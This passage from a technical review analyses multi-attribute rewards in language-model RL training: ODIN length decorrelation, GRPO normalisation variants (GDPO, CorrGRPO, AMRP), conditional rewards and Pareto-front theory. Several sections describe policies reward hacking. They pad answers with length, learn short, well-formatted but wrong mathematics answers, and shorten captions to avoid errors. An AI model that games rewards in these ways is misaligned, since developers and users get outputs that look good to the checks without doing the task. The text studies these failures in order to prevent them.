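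This conflicts in part with the result from Zhang and colleagues, where training on the ordinary overall head lowered correctness. Wu and colleagues collected their comparisons on answers from the policy they were about to train, asked annotators to look for errors before choosing, and used a KL penalty, any of which could explain the difference. Their factuality result agrees with HelpSteer2, where direct preference optimisation on pairs sorted by helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score. Training on an overall reward can evidently raise or lower correctness, depending on what decided the preferences and how far the policy moves from the responses that people judged.

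### Why relevance fell

Relevance and completeness pull against each other in this task. An answer that quotes more of the passages misses less information but includes more that the reader didn't ask for. Wu and colleagues showed how strong the conflict is by removing one attribute reward at a time. These scores are from the development set:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
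|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.123 | 94 |

Whichever attribute the team left out of the reward got worse. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it gave short, direct answers but made more things up. Smaller changes had a similar effect. When the team lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, relevance on the test set fell from 63.7 to 42.5 and factuality rose from 76.0 to 86.0.

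An overall preference reward makes the same trade-off, but its weights come implicitly from annotators' preferences. If annotators mind a missing fact more than a superfluous sentence, the reward model will score fuller answers higher, and relevance will suffer. Readers might accept that. Wu and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the relevance model disagreed with an annotator, and all of them involved background information that some readers would find useful. The lower relevance score could therefore partly reflect taste, although the extra repetition and incoherence would be harder to defend.

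### How much credit separate rewards deserve

The policy trained on three attribute rewards did at least as well on every attribute as the policy trained on the overall reward. The rewards also differed in timing, so separating the attributes may not explain this result. The first policy received its relevance and factuality rewards during the answer, while the second received its overall reward once, at the end.

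A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that the timing of rewards can matter a lot on its own. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, as the only reward. One policy received a score for the whole text. The other received, after each sentence, the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. If the toxicity of the text so far goes from 0.1 to 0.1 to 0.6 to 0.6 over three sentences, the rewards are 0, −0.5 and 0, so only the second sentence is penalised. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so apart from a constant, both policies had the same total reward to maximise.

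GPT-2 started with a toxicity score of 0.192. The whole-text reward lowered it to 0.130, and the sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081 and produced more fluent text. This experiment didn't separate attributes, so the sentence rewards' entire advantage came from more precise timing. Some of their advantage in question answering probably came from timing too.

The overall reward model was also poor. It picked the answer annotators preferred only 57.2% of the time, whereas the completeness model ranked its own pairs correctly 70.9% of the time. A stronger overall reward model, particularly one trained on more than the roughly 2,800 annotated questions available here, might have preserved relevance better.

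When annotators compared the two policies for overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the one trained with attribute rewards on 61 (30.5%) and the one trained on the overall reward on 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. That gap could easily arise by chance. The result for completeness is more convincing, with annotators preferring the attribute-reward policy on 39 questions and the other on 19. The case for separate rewards in this experiment therefore rests on the individual attributes, since the overall reward did about as well on overall quality.

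### Taking length out of the overall score

Length is the easiest attribute to study because a program can count it exactly. According to Chen and colleagues, it is also the most common form of reward hacking in practice, since human raters tend to prefer longer responses. Their model, ODIN, has a quality head and a length head on one backbone. The sum of the two scores learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and an added term pushes length into the length head:

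length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

If the quality score correlates at 0.4 with length and the length score at 0.7, the loss is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score has no linear relationship with it. During policy training, ODIN discards the length head and uses only the quality score. SMORM-F also uses an attribute label to shape the reward model and then leaves the attribute head out of the reward, but ODIN uses the label to remove the influence of length from the overall score.

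Chen and colleagues evaluated policies by plotting a win score against average response length. A language model compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model, and

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

A policy with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties scores 80, and one that only matches the starting model scores 50. Because the judge may itself favour long responses, the team trained many policies with different settings and looked for the best score at each length. ODIN gave a better trade-off between score and length than an ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with the simpler ReMax algorithm, even though the team searched more widely for good settings for the ordinary model, including capping the reward and subtracting a penalty for length.

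The experiments also tested whether training settings could control length. A larger KL penalty kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered the win score. A smaller PPO clipping range improved the best trade-off by about 2.5 points. The explicit length penalty also helped, but less than ODIN did.

Zhang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, since ODIN's gold score fell under PPO in their test. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal length and tuned the KL penalty, while Zhang and colleagues used no penalty and a gold score with no correction for length. If the gold model gives higher scores to long responses, a policy's score will drop when it stops padding its answers. It's also possible that the policy found something other than length to exploit,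 which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret the result.

Removing all correlation between the quality score and length may undervalue the most complete answers, which in the question-answering task were also the longest. The correlation also may not stay at zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the relationship between reward and length can keep changing as the policy's responses change, which is one reason they give for why a length penalty is hard to set. The same shift could reintroduce a link between length and ODIN's quality score.

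### What happens to tone

None of the rewards so far was meant to control emotional tone, so tone is a useful test of what happens to an attribute the reward doesn't target. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles with a clear positive or negative sentiment. They ran a sentiment classifier on the summaries and measured how much its scores varied. Low variance suggests the summaries are converging on a neutral tone. They also measured overlap with reference summaries using ROUGE-L, where higher is better.

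| Training | Strength of KL control (β) | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance | Loss of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | 35.8 | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 36.8 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 37.1 | 0.073 | 65% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.1 | 36.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.2 | 36.4 | 0.152 | 28% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.141 | 33% |

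Every form of preference training made the summaries score slightly better and sound more neutral. Krasitskii and colleagues report that PPO reduced variance by 30% to 40%, but the variances they list for PPO imply reductions of 12% to 65%, depending on β. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the effect, rating expressiveness at 3.4 on average before PPO and 2.1 after it. This check is small, but it makes the drift less likely to be an artifact of the classifier.

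The cause is less clear. Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty more than the reward, because a stronger penalty went with lower variance. That is the reverse of what the penalty should do. It holds the policy close to the supervised model, which had the highest variance of all. In theory, the best policy under the penalty makes each summary's probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β).

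Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write an emotional summary and a neutral one, and the neutral one earns 0.1 more reward. The optimal policy then chooses the neutral summary 88% of the time with β at 0.05, but 62% with β at 0.2. So if neutral summaries earn more reward, a stronger penalty (a higher β) should preserve more emotion. Either training didn't come close to this optimum, or something else in the set-up produced the trend.

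Their other evidence against the penalty is an analysis of which part of the objective pushed down emotional words. It gives figures of 58% for the reward, 82% for the KL penalty and 75% for PPO's clipping. They say the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on those words, but the three figures can't be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100%. Each appears to be the percentage of that component's own influence that was negative. If so, the reward also pushed emotional words down more often than up.

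Krasitskii and colleagues then weakened the KL penalty for emotional words only. With β apparently at 0.10, this raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.8 to 36.3. Setting β to 0.05 for every word preserved more of the variance (0.184), with a ROUGE-L of 36.2.

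## When does adding several rewards into one number make training neglect some of them?

Some developers use a separate reward for each attribute, such as an automatic check of the final answer and a rule about length, and combine them in a weighted sum. Training on this sum can leave an attribute worse than before, even if every reward measures its attribute correctly. This usually happens because the rewards differ in scale or difficulty and because of the way GRPO normalises the total, since addition alone doesn't cause it.

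### What the sum preserves

Let Jₖ be the policy's average reward on attribute k, and let J = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ be the average of the weighted sum. The gradient of J is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises J fastest, and it equals

∇J = Σₖ wₖ ∇Jₖ.

A developer could therefore compute a separate gradient for each attribute, add them with the same weights, and get the same update. This also holds when the gradients are estimated from samples. The basic policy-gradient method multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability and averages the results, so multiplying by the summed reward is the same as multiplying by each reward separately and adding. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change this, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

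The identity guarantees only that training follows the stated objective. Suppose an update would raise the format score by 0.07 and lower accuracy by 0.02. With equal weights, the total rises by 0.05, so training favours the update. With a weight of 4 on accuracy and 1 on format, the total would fall by 0.01. A developer who dislikes the first result needs different weights, although some trade-offs can't be reached with any weights.

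### Rewards on different scales

A reward's influence depends on its weight and on how much the reward varies between responses. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two rewards. One was the share of sampled responses that reached the same answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform and has no such limit. When they added the two rewards and then normalised the total, self-certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy suffered. Self-certainty is a poor reward to rely on, since a policy trained on it alone collapsed into templates of about 100 tokens.

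Putting every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't fully prevent training from neglecting some of them. If correctness is always 0 or 1 and coherence scores stay between 0.7 and 0.8, correctness can change an equally weighted total ten times as much as coherence can. The developer might want that difference, but can't see it from the weights.

### A run in which accuracy fell

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with three equally weighted rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses sampled per problem. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer was right. The format reward was 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for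 responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000.

| Average reward | Step 35 | Step 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 | −0.168 |
| Format and length together | 1.187 | 1.883 | +0.696 |
| Sum | 1.445 | 1.973 | +0.528 |

The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. This raised the total reward, which would have fallen only if accuracy had more than four times the weight of each other reward (0.696 / 0.168 = 4.1). Still, under equal weights a correct answer in the right format and length earns 3 and a wrong one earns 2, so the policy had not found the best outcome.

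Yuan and colleagues explain the failure in two steps. The first is profile aliasing, in which responses with different strengths get the same total. For example, a response scores 1 whether it is only correct, only well formatted or only short enough. Given the gradient identity, this is not an error in itself, because under equal weights the three responses are equally good. It becomes a problem when the developer cares more about correctness than the weights reflect.

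The second step, shortcut lock-in, explains more. Format and length are easy to learn, so they improve first, and the policy's responses become short. Correct answers then become rare, and GRPO can learn about correctness only from groups with both right and wrong responses. If every problem were equally hard, a group of eight responses would contain no correct answer 9% of the time at 25.8% accuracy and 47% of the time at 9.0% accuracy. In those groups, only format and length influence the update. The policy can therefore keep producing short, mostly wrong answers even though correct, well-formatted ones would receive a higher reward.

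### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each reward it tracks a running mean μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean, Δ. It then multiplies three factors:

- Shortfall: softplus(5 × (average of all the means − μ)), which is large for a reward that lags behind the others.
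- Volatility: 1 + σ/μ, which is large for a reward that varies a lot relative to its mean.
- Progress: softplus(−5 × Δ), which is larger for a reward that has stalled or is falling.

Here softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is smooth, close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large z. The constants are the ones used for mathematics. AMRP finally rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

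AMRP can correct so strongly that it trains almost entirely on one reward. Suppose the running means are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for both format and length, all three rewards are all-or-nothing, and none is changing. The shortfall factors are 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for the other two, the volatility factors are about 4.1 and 1.25, and the progress factors cancel. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.87, while format and length get 0.07 each.

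The table gives average results on three sets of mathematics problems. It includes two rules from DRBO, an earlier method for adjusting weights.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted double | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
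| GRPO, DRBO favouring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| GRPO, DRBO favouring fast improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.34 | 53.47 | 55.76 | 54.52 |

AMRP raised accuracy from 37.53 to 60.72 but lowered the mean of the three criteria from 75.35 to 66.75. With the criteria weighted equally, its policy is worse than the one that learned the shortcut. It outperforms the better DRBO rule only if accuracy is weighted more than five times as heavily as each of the other criteria. Many users would weight it that heavily, but that is a value judgement and has little to do with how well the method balances the criteria.

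The other GRPO rows are better evidence that equal weights went wrong. Both DRBO rules beat equal weights on all three criteria, and so did doubling the weight on accuracy. Since these runs earned more on every reward, they also scored higher on the equally weighted sum that the equal-weights run was trained to maximize. PPO with the same equal weights kept nearly all of the original accuracy, though it learned much less about format, so summing the rewards can't by itself explain the collapse under GRPO.

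Part of AMRP's shortfall may come from the token limit. Yuan and colleagues say that hard problems need longer reasoning and that responses often hit the 3,000-token limit before closing the answer block, so they do worse on both format and length. A higher limit might reduce the shortfall.

The size of the accuracy gain is also uncertain, although all 12 settings the team tried for AMRP far exceeded the 37.5 scored with equal weights. The default settings scored highest, and the other 11 averaged 57.4. The main results come from single runs. One of the three test sets, AIME, has only 30 distinct problems, which the team repeated 32 times with sampling switched off, so the repeats add little information. AMRP's 14-point lead over the best rival on AIME is a difference of about four problems.

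Equal weights did not always cause neglect. They raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9 and its format score from 20 to 98. AMRP raised accuracy further, to 18.6, with almost the same format and length scores. The two models' results may differ because DeepSeek-Math-7B had less accuracy to lose.

### Does the same happen to open-ended answers?

A second experiment rewarded long answers for correctness and for supporting citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, equal weights raised citation scores but lowered correctness for both models. One response to a question from these experiments cited the right document and fluently described a government department but didn't give the name the question asked for. AMRP raised average correctness and citation scores above those from equal weights for both models. On ELI5, correctness rose from 14.8 to 65.3 with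 Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 18.0 to 23.5 with Qwen3-4B. Correctness was also part of the reward, so an independent check of the larger gain would be worthwhile.

The third experiment most closely resembles training with the attribute heads of an ordinary reward model. Yuan and colleagues trained policies on HelpSteer2 prompts, using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as rewards.

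| Training of Qwen3-4B | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.10 | 55.25 | 63.37 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 78.50 | 77.23 | 81.02 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 79.04 | 77.94 | 81.52 |

Equal weights raised all three attributes by 18 to 23 points, and AMRP added less than one further point to each. The team explains the small gain by the high correlation between the attributes, which leaves little imbalance to correct. The same would be expected with near-duplicate ratings such as HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness. But ArmoRM also graded the finished policies, so the experiment shows that the scores rose together, not whether the answers became more correct.

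### What GRPO's division changes

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the whole group by a single factor, so the relative weighting of the rewards does not change within a group. But the factor differs from group to group, so the gradient identity no longer holds across a batch.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.1, and each group has two responses. In one group only format differs, so the total rewards are 0 and 0.1. In another only correctness differs, so they are 0 and 1. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Format therefore counts as much as correctness across these two groups, even though the developer gave correctness ten times the weight. As correct answers become rarer, more groups differ only in format. A small standard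 deviation also makes the update noisier, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows, because dividing by it magnifies random variation along with the signal.

Hu, Jing and colleagues propose CorrGRPO, which divides the centred total by the square root of the summed correlations between the rewards. In the example, only one reward varies in each group, so the divisor is 1 for both groups. The advantages are ±0.05 for format and ±0.5 for correctness, which restores the intended ratio of ten.

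### Normalising each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from a different consequence of the same division. Take two all-or-nothing rewards and two responses. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now satisfies both rewards. Their method, from NVIDIA, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

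advantage = Σₖ wₖ × (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ).

For the totals 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the advantages are still ±0.71. For 0 and 2, both rewards vary and each contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are ±1.41. A final step then rescales the advantages over the whole batch. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed normalising each objective within GRPO to prevent imbalances of scale.

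Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses in which every total is 1. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). They say that GRPO gives all three responses an advantage of zero, while GDPO gives non-zero advantages. The individual rewards do have non-zero normalised values:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, normalised | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
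| Second reward, normalised | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO gives zero advantage here too, because the two normalized rewards cancel when added. This always happens when two equally weighted rewards have the same total for every response, since any rise in one means an equal fall in the other.

The cancellation disappears if a fourth response earns neither reward. The first reward is now (1, 1, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives the first two 0.37 and the third 0.63, because fewer responses in this group earned the third one's reward.

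Whether that is an improvement depends on which reward is rare. GDPO favours the only correct answer if the second reward is correctness, but favours a well-formatted wrong answer over two correct ones if the second reward is format. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which GDPO ranks a less correct response higher.

So GDPO changes the objective as well as the precision of the signal. A yes-or-no reward earned by a fraction p of responses has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the reward by this multiplies its weight by 2 when half the responses earn it, and by 3.3 when 10% or 90% do. A format reward that nearly every response earns therefore gets as large a boost as a correctness reward that few earn, in any group where the format reward still varies. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization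 for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that when the rewards' scales all differ, separate normalisation preserves the intended weights only if a single objective has all the weight. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) rejects separate normalisation for this reason and divides all the components by one shared scale.

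Removing the rewards' scales is sensible when those scales are accidental, as with self-certainty. But if a developer deliberately made the format reward small, removing its scale undoes that choice, and the developer has to restore it through the weights.

Wang, Chen and colleagues keep GDPO's normalisation but multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its range and γ sets the strength. With γ at 1, a format reward averaging 0.94 keeps 6% of its weight, while an accuracy reward averaging 0.09 keeps 91%. They report higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, with one training run per configuration. They acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent an already good attribute from getting worse. If an attribute scores low because it can't be improved, both this method and AMRP would keep directing effort towards it.

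### How GDPO performed in its own tests

In tool calling, a model must choose a software function, fill in its inputs and follow a set format. Liu and colleagues trained each model five times and averaged the results. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8% under GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%.

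They also tried GRPO without the division, which distinguishes the totals (0, 1) from (0, 2) just as well. The resulting model reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format. The training settings came from a recipe for ordinary GRPO, so this variant may have needed different ones.

For mathematics, the two rewards were for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the mean accuracy over five test sets and the results on AIME, one of the harder sets.

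| Model | Training | Mean accuracy (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME responses over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | None | 51.7 | 29.8 | 91.5 |
| | GRPO | 51.8 | 23.1 | 10.8 |
| | GDPO | 55.0 | 29.4 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | None | 68.0 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| | GRPO | 68.3 | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| | GDPO | 68.9 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None | 71.8 | 63.7 | 71.3 |
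| | GRPO | 70.6 | 54.6 | 2.5 |
| | GDPO | 70.9 | 56.9 | 0.1 |

GDPO clearly helped the smallest model. For the other two models, its lead over GRPO in mean accuracy was less than one point. Across the 15 pairs of accuracy scores, GDPO scored higher in ten, tied in one and scored lower in four, although Liu and colleagues say that it consistently outperforms GRPO. Neither method preserved accuracy on AIME. With both, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell, so normalising the rewards separately didn't stop training from favouring the easier length reward early on.

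In coding, GDPO's benefit depended on which rewards were used. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length, GDPO raised the average pass rate over four test sets from 60.9% to 63.4%. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO left the pass rate at about 62%, but it reduced overlong responses from 16% to 12% and produced slightly fewer bugs.

### Other teams' tests of separate normalisation

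The largest effect comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) rewarded captions for making correct claims, covering the facts in a reference caption, and reading well. They weighted the three rewards equally and trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice, once normalising each reward separately and once summing the rewards before normalising.

| Training | DCScore (correct and complete) | CaptionQA (usefulness) | CapArena (preference) |
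|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Summed, then normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Summing the rewards first made the model worse on all three benchmarks than it was without training, and its captions became about a quarter shorter. Shorter captions contain fewer mistakes, so the policy may have kept its correctness reward high by covering less.

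*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for correct answers and for producing several words at once. Training was noisier and peaked lower when the two rewards were not normalised separately. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GDPO with equal weights scored 52.5 on accuracy, compared with 37.5 for GRPO, but its format score was lower, at 86 rather than 94. The mean of the three criteria was almost the same for both methods.

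Hu, Jing and colleagues found much less. They trained four coding models with seven rewards, including valid syntax, successful execution and passing every test, and averaged the share of problems solved across four test sets.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
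| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO made no difference at the three smaller sizes and gained 1.6 points at the largest. The team was comparing GDPO with its own method, so it had less reason to tune GDPO. Still, the result makes sense given the rewards. Each check depends on the one before it, since code can't pass its tests unless it runs, and the developers had already given passing the tests a weight of 0.60 and syntax only 0.05. Separate normalisation can help more when the original scales are arbitrary or the rewards conflict.

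### Paying for the easy reward only after the hard one

Another remedy is to change the reward itself. Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only for correct answers:

| Response | Ordinary sum | Conditional sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

With the condition, a long correct answer no longer ties with a short wrong one, and the policy gets no reward for a short wrong answer. The ordinary sum failed here because it rewarded brevity even in wrong answers, not because it was a single number, since the total with the condition is also a single number.

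Lowering the weight on length was less effective. With the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Training can maximize an easy reward at almost any weight if little conflicts with it. Once the length reward was conditional, lowering its weight steadily increased the number of overlong responses, so developers could use the weight to adjust the trade-off.

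On AIME, the conditional reward raised that model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. The untrained model scored 55.4%, so GDPO with the conditional reward did preserve accuracy. However, 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 0.2% under GDPO with the ordinary length reward and 85.6% before training. Averaged over all five test sets, the conditional reward did not improve GRPO's accuracy and added 1.4 points to GDPO's.

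*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' training logs, recommends conditional rewards instead of separate normalisation. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only for correct responses. This evidence is weak, because one variant crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and only one was plain GDPO. The collection's explanation is that normalising five rewards separately diluted the signal for correctness, which matches how GDPO changes the weights.

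Making an easy reward conditional on a hard one works less well when the model very rarely earns the hard one. A policy that almost never answers correctly would almost never receive the length reward either, so it would learn little about length until its accuracy improved. The condition can also leave a loophole. Ye and colleagues gave their reward for good writing only if a caption's length, relative to the reference, was within a set range. When they set only an upper limit of three times the reference length, the model wrote very short captions and scored 39.4 for correctness and completeness. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length raised the score to 54.0, but the captions became almost four times as long and did worse in the preference test.

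## What do explicit attribute objectives add if the right weights are known, and if they are not?

Separate attribute objectives add nothing if a developer knows how much each attribute should count, measures each one correctly, trains the policy perfectly on the weighted sum, and cares only about average scores. If every response has to be balanced, a weighted sum can be the wrong objective, but a different formula for combining the scores into one number fixes that. Separate objectives are most useful when nobody knows the right weights in advance, or when users want different ones.

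### Every point on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum

One policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that if policies may choose their responses at random, every policy on the front maximizes some weighted sum of the attribute scores with positive weights. Their theorem doesn't include a KL penalty, but a similar argument works with one.

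For a given prompt, a policy's average score on attribute k is

Jₖ(π) = Σ π(y) · rₖ(y),

summed over all responses y. This is linear in the probabilities π(y). Suppose policy A averages 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, and policy B averages 0.4 and 0.6. A policy that gives every response the mean of its probabilities under A and B will average exactly 0.6 and 0.4. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's KL is at most the mean of A's and B's. If A and B both stay within some KL limit, every mixture of them does too. The scores that policies can reach within that limit therefore form a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

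Through any point on the edge of a convex region, one can draw a straight line that leaves the entire region on one side. (With more than two attributes, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.) At a point on the Pareto front, such a line has the equation Σ wₖJₖ = constant, with no negative weights. No policy within the limit has a higher weighted sum, so the policy at that point maximises it. Replacing the KL limit with a penalty gives the usual training objective,

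Σ wₖJₖ(π) − β · KL,

which is the form that *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) starts from. The extreme ends of the front may need a weight of zero on some attribute.

If the weights are right and the optimisation is exact, a multi-objective method cannot find a better policy than training on the weighted sum does. When all the weights are positive, any policy with the same KL that was better on one attribute and no worse on the rest would have a higher weighted sum. The best policy can still be worse than the starting model on an attribute with a small weight.

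The KL penalty also helps with a problem that Qiu and colleagues describe. In their example, one response scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two attributes and the other scores 0.8 and 0.2. Without the penalty, every mixture of the two has a weighted sum of 0.5 under equal weights, so training could end at any of them. With any other weights, the best policy always gives the response with the higher weighted sum, so a developer who tried many weights would probably see only the two extremes.

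With a KL penalty, each set of weights has a single best policy. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the response that is better on the first attribute 50% of the time when that attribute's weight is 0.5, 65% when it is 0.55, and 77% when it is 0.6.

### Limited policies and imperfect training

The argument assumes that any mixture of two policies is also a possible policy. A neural network of fixed size may not be able to represent a mixture of two others, so the region of reachable scores can have dents, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a policy inside a dent. A developer could avoid this by choosing between the two networks at random for each prompt, but would have to store both. Qiu and colleagues show that weighted sums can also miss parts of the front when policies are deterministic, as language models are when they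 always choose the most likely next word.

Imperfect optimisation is probably the bigger problem. In the mathematics runs where accuracy collapsed, training on the equally weighted sum produced a policy that scored well below the best policy for that sum. Separate normalisation or adaptive weights can therefore help even when the developer has chosen the right weights.

### When every response has to be balanced

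Suppose a policy can give three responses to a medical question. A is correct but unreadable, B is easy to read but wrong, and C is middling in both correctness and readability.

| | Correctness | Clarity | Equally weighted mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Response C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

C never has the highest weighted sum. If correctness has weight w and clarity 1 − w, C always scores 0.45, while the better of A and B scores at least 0.5. A policy that gives A and B half the time each averages 0.5 on both attributes, so it dominates a policy that always gives C.

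But a patient who asks once gets one response, and under the mixture that response is either unreadable or wrong. Someone who wants each response to be reasonably correct and reasonably clear would choose C. The minimum of the two scores reflects this preference, and it is still a single number that PPO can maximise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the weighted sum and the minimum as two examples of functions that turn several outcomes into one value. The weighted sum fails here because it is linear, so a high score on one attribute can make up for a zero on the other.

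A KL penalty weakens this result but does not reverse it. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy gives C 23% of the time under equal weights and 98% of the time under the minimum.

The result depends on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging. In the mixture of A and B, each response has a minimum of 0, so the average minimum is 0. The minimum of the two attribute averages is 0.5, which is higher than C's 0.45. *gTLO* (2022) points out more generally that a non-linear function of average scores differs from the average of that function.

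*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that when the function is applied to the averages, as in the 2026 paper, the optimum is always on the Pareto front if the function improves whenever any one attribute does. By the convexity argument, some weighted sum would have led to the same optimum. Applying the minimum to each response, however, can select C, which isn't on the front of average scores. This amounts to adding balance, measured by the minimum, as a third attribute. With weights of 0.2 on correctness, 0.2 on clarity and 0.6 on the minimum, C scores 0.45 and the other two score 0.2.

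The minimum rewards improvement only in the lowest-scoring attribute, so a response scoring 0.45 and 0.9 ties with C. It also requires scores on comparable scales, or the attribute with the lowest range will always determine the reward.

### Rewarding responses that are good in every way

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a smoother formula. They subtract a reference value from each reward and apply the logarithm of the sigmoid function before adding:

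total = Σₖ ln σ(rₖ − reference).

If each σ is the probability that the response is good on one attribute, and these events are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every attribute.

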